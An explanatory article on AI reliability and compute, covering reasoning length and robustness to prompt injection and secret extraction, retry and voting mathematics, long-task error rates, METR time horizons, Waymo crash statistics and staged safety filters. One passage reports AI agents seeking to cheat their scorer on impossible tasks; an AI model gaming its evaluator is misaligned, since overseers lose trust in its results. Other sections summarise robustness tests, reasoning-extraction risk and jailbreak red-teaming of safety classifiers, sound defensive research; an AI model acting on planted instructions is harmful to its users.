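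Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy in image models, and it requires the developer to know the attacks in advance. Longer reasoning avoids both problems and usually improves ordinary answers. Its main drawback is the extra compute it needs.

### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights. They set the reasoning length directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Their program made a model answer when it reached the limit, and added the word "Wait" when it stopped early, to keep it reasoning. The table shows how often individual models resisted.

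| Test | Model | What counts | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions | QwQ-32B | Final answer | about 35% | about 75% |
| Keeping a secret in the prompt | QwQ-32B | Final answer | about 60% | about 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Final answer | about 70% | about 70% |
| Ignoring planted instructions | R1-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | about 90% | below 20% |

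The first three rows agree with the results from OpenAI's models, including the lack of progress on harmful requests. But the gain in the first row took much more reasoning. QwQ-32B's failure rate fell from 65% to 25% as its reasoning became 160 times longer. If each tenfold increase in length reduces the failure rate by the same proportion, halving it takes about 40 times as much reasoning. This estimate is rough because it uses only the two end points.

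In the last row, a failure is any appearance of hostile content in the reasoning, whatever the final answer is. Longer reasoning makes this more likely because every extra token is another chance of failure. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing hostile content, 100 tokens of reasoning are free of it 99% of the time, but 16,000 tokens only 20%.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password revealed in visible reasoning is as damaging as one revealed in the answer. A planted instruction that the model considers and then rejects may do no harm, unless the model uses a tool to act on it during its reasoning, before rejecting it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated that risk in a small experiment. They also point out that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal hidden reasoning, so hiding it is only a partial solution.

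### Why robust models gain more

Longer reasoning did little to protect a version of o1 that accepts images against altered photographs. The photographs fooled it 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the longest reasoning shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues suggest in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already corrupted its perception of the image. They predicted that answer-time compute would help most when the model had been trained on inputs like the attacked ones.

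They tested this on three related image-and-text models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model described an image while an attacker altered the pixels to force a particular sentence into the description. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The last two columns show how far the attacker still was from success after 300 steps, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

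| Adversarial training | Average score on other attacks | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 20.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 61.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already robust. Each figure averages only two runs, but a test with longer reasoning gave a similar result. A reasoning model with 20 billion weights gained little from reasoning longer about altered photographs, but gained much more after light adversarial training of the part that processes images. In one example, on a photograph of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

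A developer should therefore not treat training compute and answer-time compute as substitutes. For images, some adversarial training has to come first. The text attacks on o1 may have been easier to resist because they consisted mostly of ordinary words, which the models had seen in training.

### How many attempts a target takes

A developer can also run the model again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the developer can recognise a success. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep this at or below δ, the developer needs

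n = log δ / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up.

| Target reliability | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| 99% | 44 | 10 | 2 |
| 99.999% | 110 | 23 | 5 |

Under these assumptions, extra reliability takes little compute. Each further nine takes the same number of attempts, about 22 when p is 10%, and even a model that usually fails can reach five nines. The developer can also stop at the first success, so the average number of attempts is never more than 1/p.

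### Errors that repeat

Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, because some tasks are much harder for a model than others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would occur only 2% of the time. The model's successes and failures were each concentrated on certain tasks.

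*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a page of estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would solve 97% of them at least once. If only the mixed third had a 50% chance, and the other tasks always succeeded or always failed as reported, five attempts would solve only 66%.

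"Always failed" may be too strong, however. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs more than half the time. More attempts would solve some of those tasks, but at a 10% success rate, a 90% chance of at least one success takes 22 attempts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested repeated attempts with eight reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. An attempt succeeded only if both answers were right. On average, the models solved 8.2% of pairs with one attempt and 33.3% with the most attempts tested, which was 128 for seven models and 32 for the smallest model. If every pair had an 8.2% chance of being solved in each attempt, 128 attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them. The model settings differed between single and repeated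 attempts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Imperfect checkers and majority votes

That experiment used an answer key, but a developer usually has to rely on an imperfect check, such as a set of software tests. Suppose an attempt is right 10% of the time, and the check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then only 69% of the answers that pass are right. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't raise this percentage. With a model that is right 40% of the time, the same check gives 93%, so a weaker model needs a more accurate check to be equally reliable.

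Retrying until something passes can also reward cheating. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that a persistent system can succeed at an impossible task only by defeating the test. He cites an investigation of AI agents, published in August 2026, where the agents that looked for ways to cheat the scorer had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

Without a checker, a developer can take the most common answer across attempts. This works if the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time, voting selects the correct answer when the errors are spread over many different answers, but fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. In that second case, more votes make the wrong result more certain, which is why voting did not remove the consistent arithmetic errors described earlier.

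Voting also takes more attempts than checking. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, reaching 99% accuracy takes six attempts with a perfect checker and about 130 with voting.

### What a correct answer costs

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and success rate in one number, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds.

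If an attempt costs $1, the cost-of-pass is $10 at a success rate of 10% and $2.50 at 40%. A model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass, so the comparison also includes a human expert as an alternative. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest expected cost among the available models and the expert.

They applied this to ten models from 2024 and early 2025. With the expert as a fallback, adding two-digit numbers cost about 0.005 cents per problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 1.9 cents with o1. The order reversed on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, where Llama-3.1-8B cost $15.33 per problem, nearly all of it for the expert, compared with $2.85 for o1 and $2.03 for o3-mini. These prices are long out of date, since the cost of solving hard quantitative problems was halving every few months at the time. But the reversal still shows that the model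 with the lowest price per attempt can be the most expensive to use.

Erol and colleagues found that majority voting and having a model revise its own answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra compute. Voting multiplies the number of attempts but can add little accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time on two-way questions, three votes raise this to 64.8%, but the average number of attempts per correct answer rises from 1.7 to 4.6.

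That calculation leaves out the harm from wrong answers. If nobody will notice a mistake, the three votes are worthwhile once the harm from a mistake outweighs the expense of about 42 attempts. The program that pays refunds could easily meet that condition, while the one that only drafts letters for a clerk probably does not.

Cost-of-pass is also an average, and a planner may need a budget that is nearly always enough. At a success rate of 10%, the ten attempts that $10 pays for include at least one success only 65% of the time. Sunehag defines the reliable work budget as the smallest amount of computation that lets a system return an acceptable answer with a required probability. This budget covers generating, testing and selecting answers, and a correct answer counts only if the system returns it. For 90% reliability and independent attempts that each use an amount c of computation, the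 budget is 22c at a success rate of 10% and 5c at 40%, as in the first row of the table of attempts.

The measure also shows the benefit of reusing work between attempts. Suppose a model must read a long contract before answering, and reading takes 3c of compute while answering takes c. If the model rereads the contract for each of 22 attempts, the budget is 88c. If it reads the contract once and stores the result, the budget is 25c. The saving grows with the reliability target, because a stricter target takes more attempts.

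### How errors build up over long tasks

When any mistake makes a task fail, even a small error rate per step makes long tasks unreliable. If each of N steps fails independently with probability e, the task succeeds with probability (1 − e)^N. An error rate of 1% per step gives a success rate of 90% over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and 5% over 300. Finishing 100 steps with 90% reliability requires an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

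If every failure means starting again from the beginning, a 300-step task needs 46 attempts, or up to 13,800 steps, to reach 90% reliability. Liu and colleagues analyse a method that checks every step, keeps the first result that passes, and repeats only the steps that fail. In their example, a task has 100 steps, half of all results fail the check, and at most 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the whole task succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 tries in total on average. Without checks or retries, a run with a 50% chance of getting each step right would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

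The saving depends on very accurate checks. For a task of N steps and an allowed failure probability δ, the guarantee requires the share of wrong results among those accepted to be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For 90% reliability (δ = 0.1), this limit is about 0.1% for 100 steps and 0.01% for 1,000 steps. Stricter checks may take more computation or reject more correct results, and either would reduce the saving.

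The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't test this guarantee. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem of a pair 36.2% of the time without information about the first, and 57.2% of the time when the prompt included an answer to the first. But the two problems were unrelated and the prompts also gave different instructions, so the gain may not have come from reusing earlier work.

Khanal and colleagues studied how reliability changes with task length in 23,392 runs of ten open models. They used 396 tasks that they estimated would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave credit for each completed part. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a person needs is therefore an imperfect guide to how many chances a model has to go wrong.

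Some models that ranked high on medium-length tasks fell several places on the longest ones. The strongest models also lapsed into incoherent behaviour most often, in up to 19% of runs, apparently because they tried more ambitious plans. Giving models a memory of earlier steps did not improve any model's long-task score. The study used only three runs per task in each setup, which is too few to measure high reliability, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time passes all three runs about half the time.

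Changes in ranking matter for price. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per step and fails on 1% of steps, while another costs 5 cents and fails on 0.2%. Their costs-of-pass are:

| Steps | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.11 | $0.51 |
| 100 | $2.73 | $6.11 |
| 300 | $61 | $27 |

The more expensive model becomes better value when tasks reach about 200 steps. A developer who compared the two models on short tasks would choose the wrong one for long tasks.

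### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. It estimates how long each software task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to that time. The model's 50% and 80% lengths are the times at which the curve crosses those rates. Their ratio shows how much shorter tasks must be for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

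*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments on METR's results, lists a 50% length of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% length of 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14.

The apparent rise in the ratio may be noise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Dividing the ends of that interval by the original 80% length gives ratios from 5 to 63. The estimates became uncertain because the models could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

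If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, the ratio would be 3.1. The measured ratios are higher, which fits the evidence that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Models fail even some short tasks, so reaching 80% success requires much shorter tasks.

Cutting a long task into short pieces does not avoid this trade-off. A task of 2 hours 17 minutes splits into about 5.5 pieces of 25 minutes. If each piece succeeds 80% of the time, all of them succeed only 29% of the time, compared with 50% for the undivided task. If a perfect check follows each piece and each failed piece gets one independent retry, the figure rises to 80%. But METR deliberately chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces.

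Waiting for a better model is another way to raise reliability. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the trend at 80% is very similar. At that rate, a ratio of 5.5 means waiting about ten and a half months for a new model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks where the current one succeeds 50% of the time. A ratio of 14 means waiting about 16 months.

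METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curves to 99% illustrates the difficulty, since they imply lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 9 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, the more capable model, would then appear less reliable on short tasks.

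Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% length of 40 hours, ratios between 5.5 and 14 would put the 80% length at roughly three to seven hours.

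Two reanalyses from late 2026 help show how reliable the ratio is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the estimated lengths by a factor of 2.3. An error that affected all tasks equally would cancel out of the ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more serious problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model's success rate is therefore nearly constant over that range, so a small error in measuring it can greatly change an 80% length such as GPT-5's 25 minutes.

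The 80% length may also be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the projected 80% length was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The projections and the company figures are based on different tasks and different methods. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often has neither, and METR found that success rates fell substantially when people judged the overall quality of the work.

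## Deployed systems: driving records and staged safety filters

The same model can get very different results on METR's tasks and in real work, so records from public use are valuable evidence. Driverless cars have one of the longest such records. The limited resource is miles driven for the cars and compute per request for the filters that protect language models.

### How many miles a safety claim takes

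In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show statistically that they are as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the US road death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

By the 3/n bound, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show that a car's death rate is no higher than this. The table also covers two stronger claims and two more frequent outcomes, all at 95% confidence.

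| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last.

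The third row uses the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of passing. The distance grows very quickly as the two rates approach each other. An improvement of 5% instead of 20% would take 215 billion miles to show.

These figures assume that the car stays the same throughout the test and that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock call the second assumption optimistic, since US deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. They conclude that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes such estimates and points out that they rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is a poor approximation when few deaths are expected.

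The estimate of billions of test miles also comes from assuming a small improvement. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than the 2013 rate, a test of about 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that they beat that rate, calculated with exact probabilities for small counts.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo reports that its ride-hailing cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences.

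| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. Even for the last row, which is based on only three crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistical test. Its mileage is now close to RAND's requirement of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark because Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

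Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Whether a rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles matters even more. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the rate of human crashes, rather than of crashed human-driven vehicles, makes Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

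Waymo's own researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The latest one the company lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The newer data show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this kind where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169, so these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

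The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made an independent comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in the companies' reports. Only 64 of the crashes they kept involved driverless Waymo cars, so the result depends on these judgements. If they had kept twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction in crashes would have been 36%.

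Insurance claims avoid that difficulty. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Police reports, company reports and insurance claims have different flaws, so their agreement is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes of the common kinds than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates.

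None of this extends to other companies. IIHS attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise and ten to Zoox, but neither published its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but that mix would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

### New cities and new software

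Waymo's overall figure averages very different places. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles driven | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

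If Waymo moved all its cars to Los Angeles and drove exactly as it does there now, its overall reduction would fall from 82% to 65%. The human crash rate in a new city is also a poor guide to how Waymo will do there. Human drivers have more than twice as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, but Waymo's rate is no higher in San Francisco.

A city with little data can show a perfect record by chance. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none. At the human rate, it would have averaged about 1.9 there, with a 15% chance of having none. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but that sample was also small.

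The software changes too, and Waymo combines all its releases in one record. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and cars drove 5 million miles with it before anyone noticed, it would cause about three extra injury crashes, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

Judging each software release separately requires new miles for each one. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 16 million a month. At that pace, Waymo could show within a month that a release has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers, because this takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Meeting RAND's smallest mileage requirement for deaths would take about 17 months with no deaths or software changes. Waymo therefore relies on other tests to approve new releases and uses the driving record as a later check on those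 tests.

### Simulated traffic that seeks out crashes

Accelerated testing tries to reduce the number of miles needed. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to simulated traffic. The surrounding vehicles usually drive like ordinary people, but at chosen moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Importance weights then correct the results for how rare those moves are in normal traffic.

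A neural network learns when the surrounding vehicles should make such moves. Ordinary training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 accelerated tests, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary ones. To estimate the ordinary crash rate, each crash in an accelerated test was therefore counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. It took 91,000 accelerated tests to reach the same precision as 190 million ordinary ones. At 400 metres per test, that reduced the simulated driving from about 47 million miles to 23,000. Accelerated testing also cut the number of tests more than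 2,000-fold at a simulated roundabout. These reductions don't account for the compute used to train the network.

The method can also miss crashes, just as the proposals for language models described earlier can miss failures. When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the same policy they were training, the accelerated test produced many crashes but underestimated the true crash rate. Keeping the data-collection policy fixed corrected the underestimate, which they could confirm because they had also run 234 million ordinary tests. Testers who need the method because ordinary tests take too long won't be able to check their results this way.

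*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied the approach to Autoware.Universe, a free driving program. The simulated town first had to reproduce human driving, and its crash rate of 2.93 per million miles was close to the real rate of 3.00. After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

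This program crashes so often that it does not need an accelerated test, since ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on a car as safe as a human driver, where it would save the most testing. The laps were more useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, the car stopped permanently when another vehicle edged into its lane at a particular angle. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

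The test also skipped the car's cameras and other sensors by giving the program the true position of every object, so a car that fails to see a pedestrian would pass. The route had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, so the test could not reveal problems on freeways either.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* cuts testing much further, to 118 weighted cases of 15 seconds each, or less than half an hour of driving in total. With so little driving, almost all the information about rare crashes has to come from the weights.

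### Staged filters for language models

A company that offers a language model to the public can use part of its compute to block dangerous requests and answers. A staged filter does this with two checks. A cheap one examines all traffic, and an expensive one examines only what the first one flags. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per request and the first flags a share f of requests, the average cost is

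c₁ + f × c₂.

Suppose the first check uses 0.5% of the compute needed to answer a request, while the second uses 25% and catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives. Lowering the first check's threshold makes it flag more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

| Share of all requests flagged | Share of harmful requests flagged | Average extra compute | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
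| 1% | 90% | 0.75% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 98% | 1.75% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| No first check | – | 25% | 95% |

Flagging 5% of requests gives nearly all the protection of the full check with a fourteenth of the compute. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because an alarm only triggers the second check. Misses are more serious because the missed requests never reach the second check. The company also needs spare capacity. If a burst of suspicious traffic raised the flag rate from 5% to 50%, the extra compute would rise from 1.75% to 13%.

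Staging also reduces refusals of harmless requests, because the system refuses a request only if both checks flag it. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the system refuses only 1 harmless request in 2,000. The real figure would be somewhat higher, since the requests that reach the second check are the ones that look most suspicious.

Anthropic has published two versions of such a defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one filter for requests and one for answers, both trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. However, that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals in ordinary traffic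 by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute for each answer, but the evidence for its robustness came mainly from automated attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced the staged design. Its first check adds very little compute because it reads internal activations that the model has already computed. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with a single-stage filter newer than the 2025 system. Dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead by 40 therefore does not give the new overhead.

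### Failures that a field record can and cannot count

Ordinary traffic is useful for measuring false refusals, because nearly all of it is harmless, but it is a poor way to measure missed attacks. When a filter misses a harmful request, the record contains only another answered request, and the company may never learn of the miss. Developers therefore have to estimate misses from deliberate attacks, but 3,000 hours of such attacks are not a random sample, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them. Crashes are much easier to count, because they leave damage and the law requires companies to report them.

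Driving records have their own confounds. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, so there are fewer people in its cars who could be injured. This probably explains little of the safety gap, since airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the Waymo car is occupied, fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Remote workers can also help its cars in unusual situations, so the record measures the whole service, not just the driving software.

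Public use can also expose a problem that earlier tests left unresolved. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's regulator issued the order on 17 November 2026, after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Weaver's *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (2026) reports that the company had stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere by the next day. Waymo's 271 million miles of evidence could not show whether those rides were safe, because the published comparison covers only surface streets.
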